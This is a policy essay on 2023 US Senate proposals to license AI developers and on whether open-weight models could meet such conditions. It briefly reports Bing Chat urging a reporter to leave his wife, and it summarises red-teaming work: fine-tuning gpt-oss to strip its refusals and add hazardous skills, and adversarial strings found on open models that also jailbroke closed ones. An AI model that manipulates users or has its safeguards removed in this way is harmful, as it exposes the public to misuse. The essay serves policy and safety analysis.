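Blumenthal saved his main question about open models for the end. He called the issue complicated and said that open source could be "an extraordinary resource", but he was troubled by how people had already abused it. Some had modified Stable Diffusion to create sexual images of people without their consent. He also criticized Meta for giving little thought to risk before it released the first LLaMA. He said Meta had documented its safety work better for the second version, but that its business interests might still have been driving its decisions.

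The Stable Diffusion case was the clearest example at the hearing of actual harm from published weights. The proposed licenses didn't suit it well, because they were mainly meant for much larger, general-purpose models, and Stable Diffusion was an image generator. A rule against making or sharing the harmful images would have addressed the problem more directly.

Nobody on the panel developed or published large open models, so Amodei's challenge to their supporters went unanswered. Russell said he agreed with everything the other two witnesses had told Blumenthal about open source. A witness from Meta or Stability AI could have asked how much a published model adds to what criminals can already do, or whether an auditor can trust a company that never shows anyone its weights. Mostaque had raised the second question in his letter to the subcommittee in May, but no senator brought it up in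 July.

The House had heard from a broader panel a month earlier. According to the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the witnesses on June 22 included both Matheny and Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts thousands of open models on its website.

A press release from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, made the July panel sound more opposed to open models than it was. It quoted Amodei's warning about a "very dangerous path" but left out his view that existing open models posed limited risks, which was the part of his testimony most useful for deciding which models should require a license.

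None of the witnesses put open release at the top of their lists when Hawley asked each of them for one or two things Congress should do immediately. Russell chose a new agency and the removal of unsafe systems from the market, Bengio added heavy investment in safety, and Amodei chose testing and auditing. These answers date from 2023 and are not a reliable guide to what Amodei or Bengio thinks about open weights in 2026.

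Bengio gave the best argument for an agency, which was that nobody could predict what rules AI would need in two or three years, so Congress could not write them all into a law. A single agency could keep changing the rules and represent the United States in talks with other countries. Blumenthal agreed, and closed the hearing by calling for an agency that would be "agile, nimble, and fast". But this would have left a great deal to the agency. The witnesses had not agreed on whether it should be able to stop a developer from publishing a model that had passed its tests, and Blumenthal did not ask them.

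## The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of September 2023

On September 8, 2023, six weeks after the July hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley announced their plan for a federal AI law. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, quoted Blumenthal calling it "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for enforceable protections against AI. He hoped to finish a detailed proposal by the end of the year, but the senators did not turn the framework into a bill in 2023 or 2024.

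Blumenthal and Hawley were the only people proposing licensing that year who could have introduced a bill themselves, but their framework is only about 500 words long. The text released by Senator Blumenthal's office has five parts, on licensing, liability, national security, transparency, and protecting consumers and children. The parts on liability and national security could have affected open weights as much as the licensing requirement.

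### A license in the heading, registration in the text

The first part is headed "Establish a Licensing Regime Administered by an Independent Oversight Body", but the sentence after the heading only requires companies that develop certain models to "register" with that body, and a duty to register does not let officials stop anyone.

The next two sentences describe something closer to a license. A developer would have to maintain four programs:

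- risk management
- testing before deployment
- data governance, which usually means controls on the data a company collects and uses for training
- reporting of adverse incidents, such as failures that harm people

The oversight body could also audit "companies seeking licenses". A company seeking a license can presumably be refused one, so the senators probably intended a license and used "register" loosely. People at the time mostly understood it that way. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) reported that only licensed companies would be allowed to work on models like GPT-4. In the senators' announcement, the Office of Senator Blumenthal listed "license requirements" first among the framework's principles. But the framework never states that a company may not train or release a model without a license, and a bill would have had to state this.

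The framework also lacks a standard for refusing a license. Its four conditions require a developer to have certain programs but do not specify what results those programs must produce. Altman and Amodei had wanted models to pass their tests, whereas the senators asked only for a testing program. Under a literal reading, a company could test its model carefully, find that it helps people make pathogens, and still qualify. Officials might have argued that a company that ignores such a result has no real risk management program. That reading would be sensible, but a company that lost its license could have challenged it in court.

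The framework seems to license companies, as bank regulators do, rather than individual models. It does not specify whether a licensed company would need new permission for its next model, or whether the license covers training, release or both. It also doesn't mention revoking a license. The oversight body's staff would follow strict conflict-of-interest rules to prevent regulatory capture, which Marcus had warned about in May. State attorneys general, an office both senators had once held, might share enforcement.

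### Which developers would need one

The framework covers two kinds of developers, one of which makes "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)". OpenAI had released GPT-4 that March, so the framework's license would have applied to a product already on the market, unlike the license Altman had described to Hirono.

The senators gave no compute threshold, number of parameters or list of dangerous capabilities, so the scope of the licensing requirement depends on the word "sophisticated". The word clearly covers GPT-4 and excludes a spam filter. It is unclear whether it covers Meta's LLaMA models, which were much less capable than GPT-4 but among the best that anyone could download.

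The framework would also require licenses for developers of models "used in high-risk situations (e.g., facial recognition)". These models can be small and cheap to train, so they could fall below a compute threshold. Including them makes the framework much broader than a license for frontier AI. It has no exemption for small companies, universities or open-source projects.

This category would have been awkward for anyone who publishes a model, because the risk comes from how somebody uses the model but the duty to register falls on the company that developed it. A company that hosts an image-recognition model can forbid customers to identify faces with it and close the accounts of those who do, whereas one that has published the model may first learn from a news report that a police department is using it for surveillance. Under the framework's wording, the developer might then need a license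 because of what the police department did. A bill could have avoided this by requiring the police department to get the license instead.

The framework does not mention open-source models or weights, although the senators were aware of the issue and had written to Meta about it three months earlier.

### The letter to Meta about the LLaMA leak

On June 6, 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley sent Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, a five-page letter about the LLaMA leak. In it, they accepted much of the case for open models (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2023). They agreed that outsiders with the full model can find its weaknesses, develop safeguards, and do research that is harder with closed systems like GPT-4. The senators also worried that keeping AI expertise inside a few companies would protect those companies from competition.

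But the senators concluded that "at least at this stage", developers could update and control centralized models more effectively, while a published model would always be available to criminals. They thought the leak did not excuse Meta, because the company should have known that the weights would spread once it sent them to researchers. It also seemed to them to have done no meaningful risk assessment. A developer that shared its weights with many outsiders could therefore have expected little sympathy from the senators if someone leaked them.

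The senators' evidence of danger was thin. They compared how two models responded to a request for a note pretending to be from someone's son who needs money. ChatGPT refused and LLaMA wrote the note. This is good evidence that LLaMA had few safeguards, but it shows almost no marginal risk, since a swindler can write such a note without help. The misuse of LLaMA they had found was mild, such as people automating their Tinder conversations. Some of their more serious examples, including malware and financial fraud, involved ChatGPT, a hosted model. They also wrote that pornographic deepfakes feature women 96% of the time, but the headline of the article they cited gives 96% as the share of deepfake videos that are pornographic.

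The senators' June letter to Meta is a better guide to what they might have wanted from a license. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering an API or a "sandbox", a restricted environment where researchers could run the model without receiving a copy. They also asked when Meta thought full access was necessary despite the risk, and whether it had a policy for keeping some models from the public, perhaps based on their ability at particular tasks or their number of parameters. The senators were therefore already considering capability and size as possible limits on open release, but they put neither in the framework.

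Blumenthal and Hawley had described the LLaMA leak as a significant increase in the "sophistication" of the models available to the public, and asked when it was appropriate to release "sophisticated AI models" openly. If they meant the same thing by "sophisticated" in the September framework, LLaMA would have needed a license.

The senators asked for answers by June 15. Zuckerberg declined to comment publicly but told employees that week that Meta remained committed to an "open science-based approach", according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat to open-source*. Soon afterward, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* reported plans for a version that businesses could use. Meta had released the second version of LLaMA by the July hearing.

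Several AI researchers and executives defended the release. Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, told VentureBeat that the risk was acceptable because the LLaMA models were smaller and less capable than the best ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He thought it was often better to regulate the use of a technology than access to it. Vipul Ved Prakash, who ran Together and had helped build a widely used anti-spam system, said spammers had much cheaper tools than language models. Manning also pointed out that an institute backed by the UAE government had already released a better model, so withholding LLaMA would have made little difference. That argument is fair for LLaMA but would be weaker for a model well ahead of every foreign one.

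Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, saw the letter as a threat. He feared that lawmakers would restrict open source by pressuring companies, "without formally regulating" it. If the senators meant to intimidate Meta, they failed, though a smaller company might have been less willing to ignore them.

### How other parts of the framework could reach weights

**National security.** The senators wanted Congress to limit the transfer of "advanced A.I. models" to China, Russia and other adversaries, and to countries that commit gross human rights violations. Such limits are very hard to reconcile with open release, because weights that anyone can download are also available to people in China. The developer could block Chinese internet addresses, but the LLaMA torrents showed that one person with the file can pass it to everyone else.

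Congress would have had to decide whether posting a file publicly online counts as transferring it to every country where people can download it. If so, publishing the weights of an advanced model would break the export rules even if the developer had a license and the model had passed every test. The senators wrote "limit", not "prohibit", so Congress could have exempted public releases or applied the rule only to the most capable models. But the framework doesn't define "advanced" or "sophisticated".

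Smith later suggested an export system that would work only for hosted models. The government might let Nvidia ship chips to a country it had some concerns about, provided the chips went to a licensed data center run by a trusted company. The model would run securely there, and the operator would check its customers and block certain uses. These controls would achieve much less if people in that country could download an equally good model.

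Under the framework, AI companies would be liable to the oversight body, and to victims in court, when "their models and systems" violated privacy or civil rights or caused other legally recognized harm. The senators also wanted Congress to clarify that AI companies could not use Section 230, the law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

Unlike a revoked license, liability could still matter after people had downloaded the weights. But it would be hard to decide whether a model was still the developer's after a stranger had fine-tuned it. If it was, the company could face lawsuits for years over copies it couldn't fix, and its lawyers might advise against publishing weights even when its license allowed it. Otherwise, victims would have to find whoever ran the model. The framework would let them sue these "perpetrators" too, but many would be anonymous or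 have no money.

The senators also asked Congress to ban some harms directly, including sexual deepfakes of real people made without their consent. Such a ban would apply to whoever makes the image, whatever model they use.

The framework's transparency provisions would require developers to disclose information about their training data and their models' accuracy, limitations and safety, and to give independent researchers the data needed to evaluate performance. An open developer could probably do this at least as easily as a closed one. A duty to watermark deepfakes or otherwise disclose that AI made them would be harder for an open developer to meet, since someone running a downloaded image generator can leave the watermark out.

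### The hearing of September 12

Four days after the announcement, Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist; Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University; and Smith. "There will be regulation," Blumenthal said, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. "The only question is, how soon and what?"

Smith endorsed the license, calling it "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios", though not enough to solve every problem. He said a company shouldn't be able to offer a covered model or application without a license, just as people can't drive without one. Other agencies would keep their powers, so the FDA, for example, would still approve drugs.

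Smith's written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (2023), repeats much of Microsoft's May plan but is more cautious about the effect on open source. It lists the effect on open-source models among the "critical consequences and details to deeply consider" and says the country needs an innovative open-source ecosystem. It is firmer than the May paper about where models could run, saying that developers of highly capable models "would have to use licensed AI cloud infrastructure" to meet their duty to know their cloud.

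Senator Ossoff, who had pressed Altman for a definition in May, asked Smith whether a license should cover only the most powerful models of the moment or every model above a fixed level of capability. Smith said that GPT-4 might do 10,000 things well but would be fairly easy to regulate, because only a handful of companies could build anything like it. He then imagined a university researcher making an open-source model that did only four things well and needed far fewer chips. If someone could use that model to create a virus that spread around the world, he said, it would need controls too.

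Smith called this "the conundrum." If the researcher needed a license, it could be so hard to get that only big companies had one. A requirement limited to the biggest models would not prevent the virus. He said Microsoft was building safety systems into its data centers so that open-source models could run there without causing this kind of harm. Those systems would restrain Microsoft's customers, but someone who wanted to make the virus could download the model and run it elsewhere.

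Ossoff then asked what the license would permit. Smith said it should mostly be a license to deploy, though a developer might also have to tell an independent authority when a training run began and ended. He compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of a new Boeing airplane before an airline can fly it. In his example, OpenAI would need a license before releasing a future "GPT-12," but Microsoft would not need another one to put the model in its Office programs. Smith praised the senators' plan, but his answer filled one of its largest gaps with a license for each model, granted after officials had found it safe. That is considerably stricter than anything in the framework's text.

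Hawley spent little time on licensing and questioned Smith mainly about jobs, Microsoft's business in China and whether 13-year-olds should be able to use the company's chatbot, Bing Chat, which had urged a *New York Times* reporter to leave his wife. Smith replied that the chatbot had only 20,000 users at the time and that Microsoft had fixed the problem the next day. It could do so because it hosted the chatbot. When Hawley asked why parents should trust Microsoft, Smith said he wasn't asking for trust, and that this was the reason for a licensing obligation. Hawley answered that no such obligation existed at the time.

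**Dally would have licensed uses of AI.** In his prepared statement, Dally (2023) wrote that people already need licenses for risky work such as flying, medicine and banking, and that AI services in high-risk sectors "should be subject to licensing requirements as well". At the hearing he softened this to "could". He told Ossoff that a model that chooses a medical procedure can endanger a patient, while one that controls a building's temperature at worst wastes some power. Under his approach, a hospital's AI service might need a license, but the developer of the underlying model might not.

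Dally defined frontier models as future ones that would "vastly exceed the capabilities of anything we have today", and excluded ChatGPT and Llama. A license for frontier models in his sense would have covered nothing on the market, whereas the senators had named GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need one. He thought millions of users had explored the existing models thoroughly enough to understand their limits, which was optimistic, since users kept finding new jailbreaks. He wanted startups building foundation models to face the same regulation as any other business.

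Dally also doubted that the United States could control who develops AI. He said that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle" because researchers had published the algorithms and many developers had released their models. He argued that no country or company controlled a "chokepoint", and that developers who couldn't build models in the United States would build them elsewhere. He told Ossoff that even a very large model's weights would fit on a USB drive. He concluded that governments could effectively regulate the use and deployment of models but would struggle to regulate their creation.

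Officials probably can't control weights after release because the file is so small, but they might still be able to control them beforehand. A developer can carry a finished model in a pocket but needs thousands of chips to train a large one, and Smith's plan to license data centers relied on this. Nvidia sold those chips, so it had an obvious interest in persuading senators that they were not a chokepoint. Dally warned that if foreign customers couldn't buy American chips, they would buy from another company, and programmers would start writing software for that company's chips.

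**Hartzog thought the conditions were too weak.** In his prepared testimony, Hartzog (2023) called audits, assessments and certifications "half-measures". He considered them necessary but argued that companies reduce them to box-checking and continue the same harmful business. He was mainly criticizing earlier policies that the industry had promoted, and he praised the senators for combining several tools. But his criticism also applies to the license. Three of its four conditions are internal programs that a company could satisfy largely with paperwork, and the fourth, incident reporting, happens after the harm.

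Hartzog wanted strict duties of loyalty and care toward the people whose data and lives AI systems affect, liability for dangerous designs, and bans on emotion recognition, predictive policing, social scoring and biometric surveillance in public places. He told Senator Marsha Blackburn that facial recognition was so dangerous that the government should prohibit it. The senators had used facial recognition as their example of something a company could do with a license. Hartzog objected that if lawmakers go straight to writing safeguards, they never ask whether a system should exist at all.

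Hartzog also suggested borrowing from product liability law, under which a company can be responsible for selling a product with a defective design. He did not apply the idea to open weights, but a victim might argue that a published model has a defective design if anyone can remove its safeguards. The developer could reply with Howard's comparison to computers and pens.

Ossoff asked Hartzog how anyone could police a small but dangerous model after training, when a person might load it onto an offline device. Hartzog agreed there were limits to what officials could know. He was more worried that governments would try to track every model anyway, with "a level of surveillance that we've never before seen", and still fail.

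Kennedy doubted that Congress was ready to legislate on this scale. He said senators were "not nearly ready" to write a bill that looked "like somebody designed it on purpose", and expected them to take baby steps. He preferred to start with a bill he had written with Senator Brian Schatz, which would make companies tell people when AI had generated what they were seeing and who owned the system.

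### Requests for definitions and thresholds

Two Washington research and advocacy groups supported the idea of licensing but wanted the senators to add what the framework left out. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote that before licensing AI companies, the government would have to define safety, responsibility and the harms that companies must prevent. CSET's executive director had told a House committee in June that the country might need a new agency to license AI software.

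CSET suggested starting with its work on the AI Incident Database, a catalog of harms that AI systems have already caused. That would help an agency decide which incidents companies must report. It would be less useful for deciding whether to refuse a license to a new model, because the worst dangers the July witnesses described had never happened.

The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) was more enthusiastic. The center, which thought runaway AI could cause a catastrophe within 3 to 10 years, read the framework as requiring companies to "apply for and receive a license". It wanted the law to include specific thresholds, which the oversight body would adjust as algorithms became more efficient. Models that clearly posed no catastrophic risk, such as those for fraud detection or self-driving vehicles, would get approval through a "fast-track" form.

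The center also proposed much tougher liability. If a criminal who misused a model couldn't pay for the damage, the victim could recover all of it from the developer. For harm above $100 million, the developer would have to pay even without proof that it had been careless. A company that published its weights would take on the risk of every large disaster anyone caused with them, and few companies could insure against that.

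The Center for AI Policy also addressed sharing weights more directly than the senators had. It wanted the licensing body to evaluate which "model components" a developer planned to share, with whom, and how it would prevent unauthorized access. Weights are the most important of those components, so a developer would have had to disclose a planned open release in its application and persuade officials to accept it. The center cited the senators' letter to Meta as a source of possible questions.

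## Could a developer have met the license conditions and still published the weights?

A developer could have met the license conditions and still published the weights if the model stayed harmless after other people had retrained it. None of the four proposals explicitly prohibited open release, and a developer could do most of what they required before release whether it planned to publish the model or host it. The duties after release would have been harder to meet, because several depend on the developer being able to see how people use the model, choose who has it or take it back, which it can't do once it has published the weights.

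### The conditions one by one

| Condition | Who proposed it | Can an open-weight developer meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | All four | Fully | It still controls the model, though it must also test fine-tuned versions |
| Outside audit | All four | Fully | It can give auditors private access before release |
| Incident reporting | Anderljung and colleagues; the senators | Partly | It can report what it hears about, but it doesn't see how people use the model |
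| Security against theft | OpenAI; Microsoft; Anderljung and colleagues | Partly | It can guard the weights only until release |
| Customer checks | Microsoft; Anderljung and colleagues, for risky models | Not at all | Anyone can download a copy or pass one on |
| Limits on fine-tuning | Anderljung and colleagues, for risky models | Not at all | It can forbid some fine-tuning in its terms of use but can't prevent it |
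| Monitoring | Microsoft; Anderljung and colleagues | Partly | It can follow research and news reports but not private use |
| Roll-back | Anderljung and colleagues | Not at all | Existing copies keep working |
| Revocation | OpenAI; Anderljung and colleagues | Partly | It can stop distributing the model but can't withdraw copies |

Testing is harder for a developer that plans to publish the weights. A developer that hosts its model can test it with the safeguards on, because that is how users will encounter it, but one that releases the weights has to find out what the model could do after other people modify it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) therefore recommends letting testers fine-tune a model before any open release. Its example is Stable Diffusion, whose safety filter anyone could remove by deleting a single line of code. Stability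 AI later removed inappropriate content from the training data instead.

A license would depend on an audit done before release, when open-weight and closed developers both still control access to their models. Open weights make some audits easier after release, since any researcher or journalist can examine the model without asking permission, but they give the developer no advantage in the licensing audit. Either kind of developer could look for a lenient auditor if the law let it choose.

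Protecting weights from theft still makes sense when the developer intends to publish them, because a thief who takes them before testing is finished will have them even if the model fails. The security condition would rule out publication only if it lasted as long as the license did.

A developer's ability to monitor use and report incidents depends on where people run the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes three possibilities: a person's own computer, rented cloud machines, and services such as Together that specialize in hosting models. The developer sees none of this activity by default. It might be able to arrange some monitoring with the specialized services, because they know which models their customers run. But anyone who wanted to avoid monitoring could use their own computer.

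An open-weight developer can repeat its risk assessment when new techniques appear, as Anderljung and colleagues wanted, but it can do little about a published model if the reassessment finds serious risks.

Publishing a safer version would help less than it does with ordinary software. A security update usually protects the person who installs it. An update that makes an AI model safer often removes an ability, as Seger and colleagues point out, so people who want that ability have a reason to keep the old version. There may also be many versions to replace. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers that favors open models, reports that developers had shared 140,000 models derived from Meta's Llama and 160,000 derived from Alibaba's Qwen.

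### Each proposal as a whole

**The Blumenthal–Hawley framework** had the easiest conditions to meet. An open-weight developer could run all four programs listed in the text from Senator Blumenthal's office, although its incident reports would be incomplete. The license conditions therefore did not rule out publishing the weights.

Other parts of the framework might have prevented developers from publishing weights, especially its limits on transferring models abroad and its liability rules. Kapoor and colleagues single out the senators' liability proposal, writing that open developers would find it difficult to comply with if courts held them responsible for their models no matter how other people had adapted them.

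OpenAI's proposal would have allowed a developer to publish a model's weights if the tests covered fine-tuned versions and the model still scored below the danger level. Once the weights were public, the threat of losing the license would have been weak for that model, but it could still have mattered to a company that wanted permission for its next one.

Microsoft's plan was the hardest to reconcile with open weights. It would have required licensed models to run in licensed data centers, so a developer could not have offered even a harmless model for public download unless the regulator granted a waiver.

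"Frontier AI Regulation" sorts models into four risk tiers, and whether a developer could publish the weights depends on the tier. A developer could publish the weights of a model in the lowest tier immediately. In the second tier, a public download would break any limit on giving the weights to high-risk parties, so the developer might have to host the model until the monitoring period ended. The third tier's identity checks and limits on fine-tuning would rule out publication, and the fourth tier allows no deployment.

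### Which open models would have needed a license?

A developer would have had to meet these conditions only if its model crossed the threshold for a license. The rule of thumb given earlier, six times the active parameters times the training tokens, is enough to check some of the best-known open-weight models released since 2023 against that threshold. Tramel's *synthetic pretraining tracker* lists these figures for DBRX, from the software company Databricks, and for Microsoft's Phi-3 medium.

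| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Share of 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁴? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38% | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3% | No | Yes |
| DBRX (March 2024) | 36 billion | 12 trillion | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.6% | No | Yes |
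| Phi-3 medium (April 2024) | 14 billion | 4.8 trillion | 4.0 × 10²³ | 0.4% | No | No |

None of these models reached 10²⁶ FLOP, so none would have needed a license at that threshold. But Anderljung and colleagues suggested minimal requirements for open models one or two orders of magnitude below the main threshold. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have covered only Llama 3.1, and one of 10²⁴ would have covered every model in the table except Phi-3 medium.

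Meta's best open models of 2023 were smaller still. According to Kapoor and colleagues, training the whole Llama 2 series took 3.3 million hours on Nvidia A100 chips, which would have cost around $6 million to rent. Even if the chips had run at full speed throughout, the total for all the models would be 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A law would have needed to state which parameters to count when estimating training compute. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Estimating its training compute from all 671 billion would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high and would put the model well above the 10²⁵ line instead of below it.

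DeepSeek-V3 also shows that training computation can be a poor measure of ability. DeepSeek reported that its model beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, although by this estimate it used less than a tenth of the computation. A regulator using a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have examined Llama 3.1 405B but not DeepSeek-V3.

A threshold that fell over time would have covered open models fairly quickly. Suppose Congress had adopted 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2023 and lowered it by a factor of three each year, to match the slowest estimate of algorithmic progress cited earlier. When Meta published Llama 3.1 a year later, the threshold would have been 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Meta would have needed a license. DeepSeek-V3, released that December, would still have been at about a sixth of the threshold.

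By 2026, hosted models had passed the original compute threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of general capability.

A model four months behind the frontier in ability could fall on either side of a compute threshold. A model with as many active parameters as DeepSeek-V3 would need about 450 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, 30 times as many as DeepSeek used. A developer using efficient designs could therefore come close to the frontier without needing a license.

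A capability threshold would be much more likely to cover the best open models of 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* described an experiment with GLM 5.3, which anyone can download. Firefox's developers had published security fixes that had not yet reached users, and the model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser. An official looking for dangerous hacking ability would have good reason to examine such a model before its weights were published.

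### Why hosting might have been the practical result

Suppose an agency's tests miss a serious danger in one of the fifty models it approves. If that model is hosted, the agency can order it off the market once the danger is discovered, but if its weights have been published, the agency can't recall the copies people have downloaded. An official who knows this would want much stronger evidence before allowing publication, even if the law set the same standard for both kinds of release.

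That evidence would be hard to produce. "Frontier AI Regulation" takes account of later improvements by other people even in its lowest tier, and a developer can test only the improvements that exist on the day of release, not techniques invented later. The models that need a license would also be the ones closest to being dangerous, so they would leave the least room for error.

Seger and colleagues add that publishing one model can weaken the safeguards on others. Researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to find strings of characters that made those models obey harmful requests. The same method worked on GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard, whose weights were private. A regulator could reasonably count this against an open release, though it is also evidence that keeping weights private did not by itself make those three models secure.

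The paper predicted that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to publish, "at least initially", and listed licensing among the ways to enforce safe release. It did not claim that existing models were already too risky.

AI Frontiers argues that companies with closed models can more easily satisfy licensing, export and liability rules because they control who uses their models. It also warns that courts and agencies might rely on customs that come mostly from closed developers. A license based on those customs could have made monitoring through an API seem like the normal precaution. An open-weight developer would then have had to persuade officials to accept an unfamiliar alternative, and its lawyers might have advised it not to try.

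Nobel and colleagues likewise write that some licensing and certification schemes would in practice prevent the open release of some frontier models. But their example is a 2024 California bill, which imposed duties after release that the senators' framework did not.

Even without a licensing requirement, some companies were moving toward keeping their best models hosted. AI Frontiers notes that OpenAI published an open model in August 2025 that was weaker than the hosted GPT-5 it launched two days later, and that Meta, long a supporter of open models, suggested it might keep its most capable future ones private. A license requirement would have changed little for companies like these, but it would have mattered more to a developer that wanted to publish a model as good as the leading ones.

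### Marginal risk and the case for publication

A regulator that asked only whether a model could help a criminal would refuse almost everything, including search engines. Marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people can already do, is a better test, and Kapoor and colleagues give a procedure for estimating it:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attacker is and what resources they have.
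2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defenses that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could build new defenses.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They used the procedure to assess seven earlier studies of how people might misuse open models and found six of the analyses incomplete. Most of the studies therefore could not show an increase in risk by themselves, though this did not prove that the models were safe. On biological weapons, they cited two experiments in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to the necessary information, compared with the internet.

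The procedure can also count against open release. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open image generators added considerably to the risk of fake sexual images. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but a fine-tuned model lets someone without any skill make them of a particular person, and may run on a phone or laptop. The researchers judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too.

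Those judgments were made in early 2024, and the one about software flaws now looks out of date. It depended on attackers not gaining a dramatic advantage as models improved. The GLM 5.3 experiment is a reason to doubt that, because the model could attack users before they received the fix.

The result also depends heavily on what the regulator compares the model with. Compared with a search engine, GLM 5.3 adds a lot to what an attacker can do. It adds less compared with the best hosted models, if attackers can get past the hosts' safeguards. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts those models six to seven months ahead of open ones in cyber capability. GLM 5.3 may add very little compared with an open model that is already nearly as good. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to compare a model with what people could achieve without it, but they did not specify whether that included misusing a rival's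 hosted model, so a licensing agency would have had to decide.

A licensing agency could have approved many open releases if it had judged models by marginal risk, meaning the risk they added beyond what was already available. A developer would have needed to show that this added risk was small even after a capable attacker fine-tuned its model. OpenAI tried to show this in 2025.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

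Before OpenAI published the weights of two language models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025, it tried to make the larger one as dangerous as it could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not afford to build such a model from scratch.

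Researchers first removed the model's refusals by training it further and rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and with a little adjustment they could do this without reducing its general ability. A license that relied on a published model's refusals would therefore have provided very little protection.

They then tried to add dangerous skills to the model. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory instructions with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

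The biology training worked better than the hacking training. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts, who scored about 20%. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On professional-level hacking challenges, any improvement was within the margin of error. Without hints, every model tested failed every task in simulated computer networks.

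OpenAI compared the results with those of o3, one of its hosted models, which it had rated below "High" risk. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Fine-tuned gpt-oss did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and worse on the rest. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the two were about equal on average, and gpt-oss scored roughly three to five points higher than a version of DeepSeek's open R1 model that could browse the web.

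OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk.

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss is the best evidence that an open-weight developer could have satisfied a demanding license. OpenAI tested the model without its safeguards, brought in outside testers and compared the results with what was already available. The model might not have needed a license under OpenAI's own 2023 proposals, since it fell below the level that OpenAI considered dangerous.

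The study has limits that a regulator would want to examine. Wallace and colleagues had little training data for some skills and used fairly simple tools, so a real attacker might do better. They did not fine-tune the rival open models in the same way, which probably exaggerated gpt-oss's risk relative to theirs. Some results were too noisy to separate similar models. OpenAI also graded a model it wanted to release, whereas under a license an official would have made the decision.

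A university or small company might also be unable to afford the test OpenAI ran, even for a harmless model. OpenAI used its own advanced training methods and assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget. If the government wanted such developers to apply, it would probably have had to run the test for them or pay for it.

Marginal risk also becomes a less reliable measure as companies publish more models. Suppose each new open model scores two points higher than the last on a test of dangerous ability. An agency that looks only at the latest increase might approve ten in a row, and the tenth would score 18 points higher than the first. Wallace and colleagues warned about this gradual rise and recommended considering absolute risk as well. They thought even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

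OpenAI's treatment of its other models suggests when a license would have prevented publication. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product, as High in biology. A month later it published gpt-oss after finding that even the fine-tuned version stayed below that level. A license with the same threshold would have allowed the release of gpt-oss but kept a model like ChatGPT Agent on its developer's servers.

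### Can safeguards survive fine-tuning?

A developer could publish more capable models if it could build in safeguards that others could not remove. In 2023 Seger and colleagues wrote that there was no reliable way to do this. Two years later, people were still openly distributing "uncensored" versions of popular models, and Wallace and colleagues wrote that future releases would probably need better protection against harmful fine-tuning, among other things.

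One promising approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Fine-tuning can easily make a model output information it has already learned, but to add missing information, an attacker has to find and prepare the material. O'Brien and colleagues reported in 2025 that this kind of filtering made open models more resistant to tampering.

OpenAI had less success. It filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had similar general ability and whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. More thorough filtering might work better, but it could make a model less useful to honest biologists.

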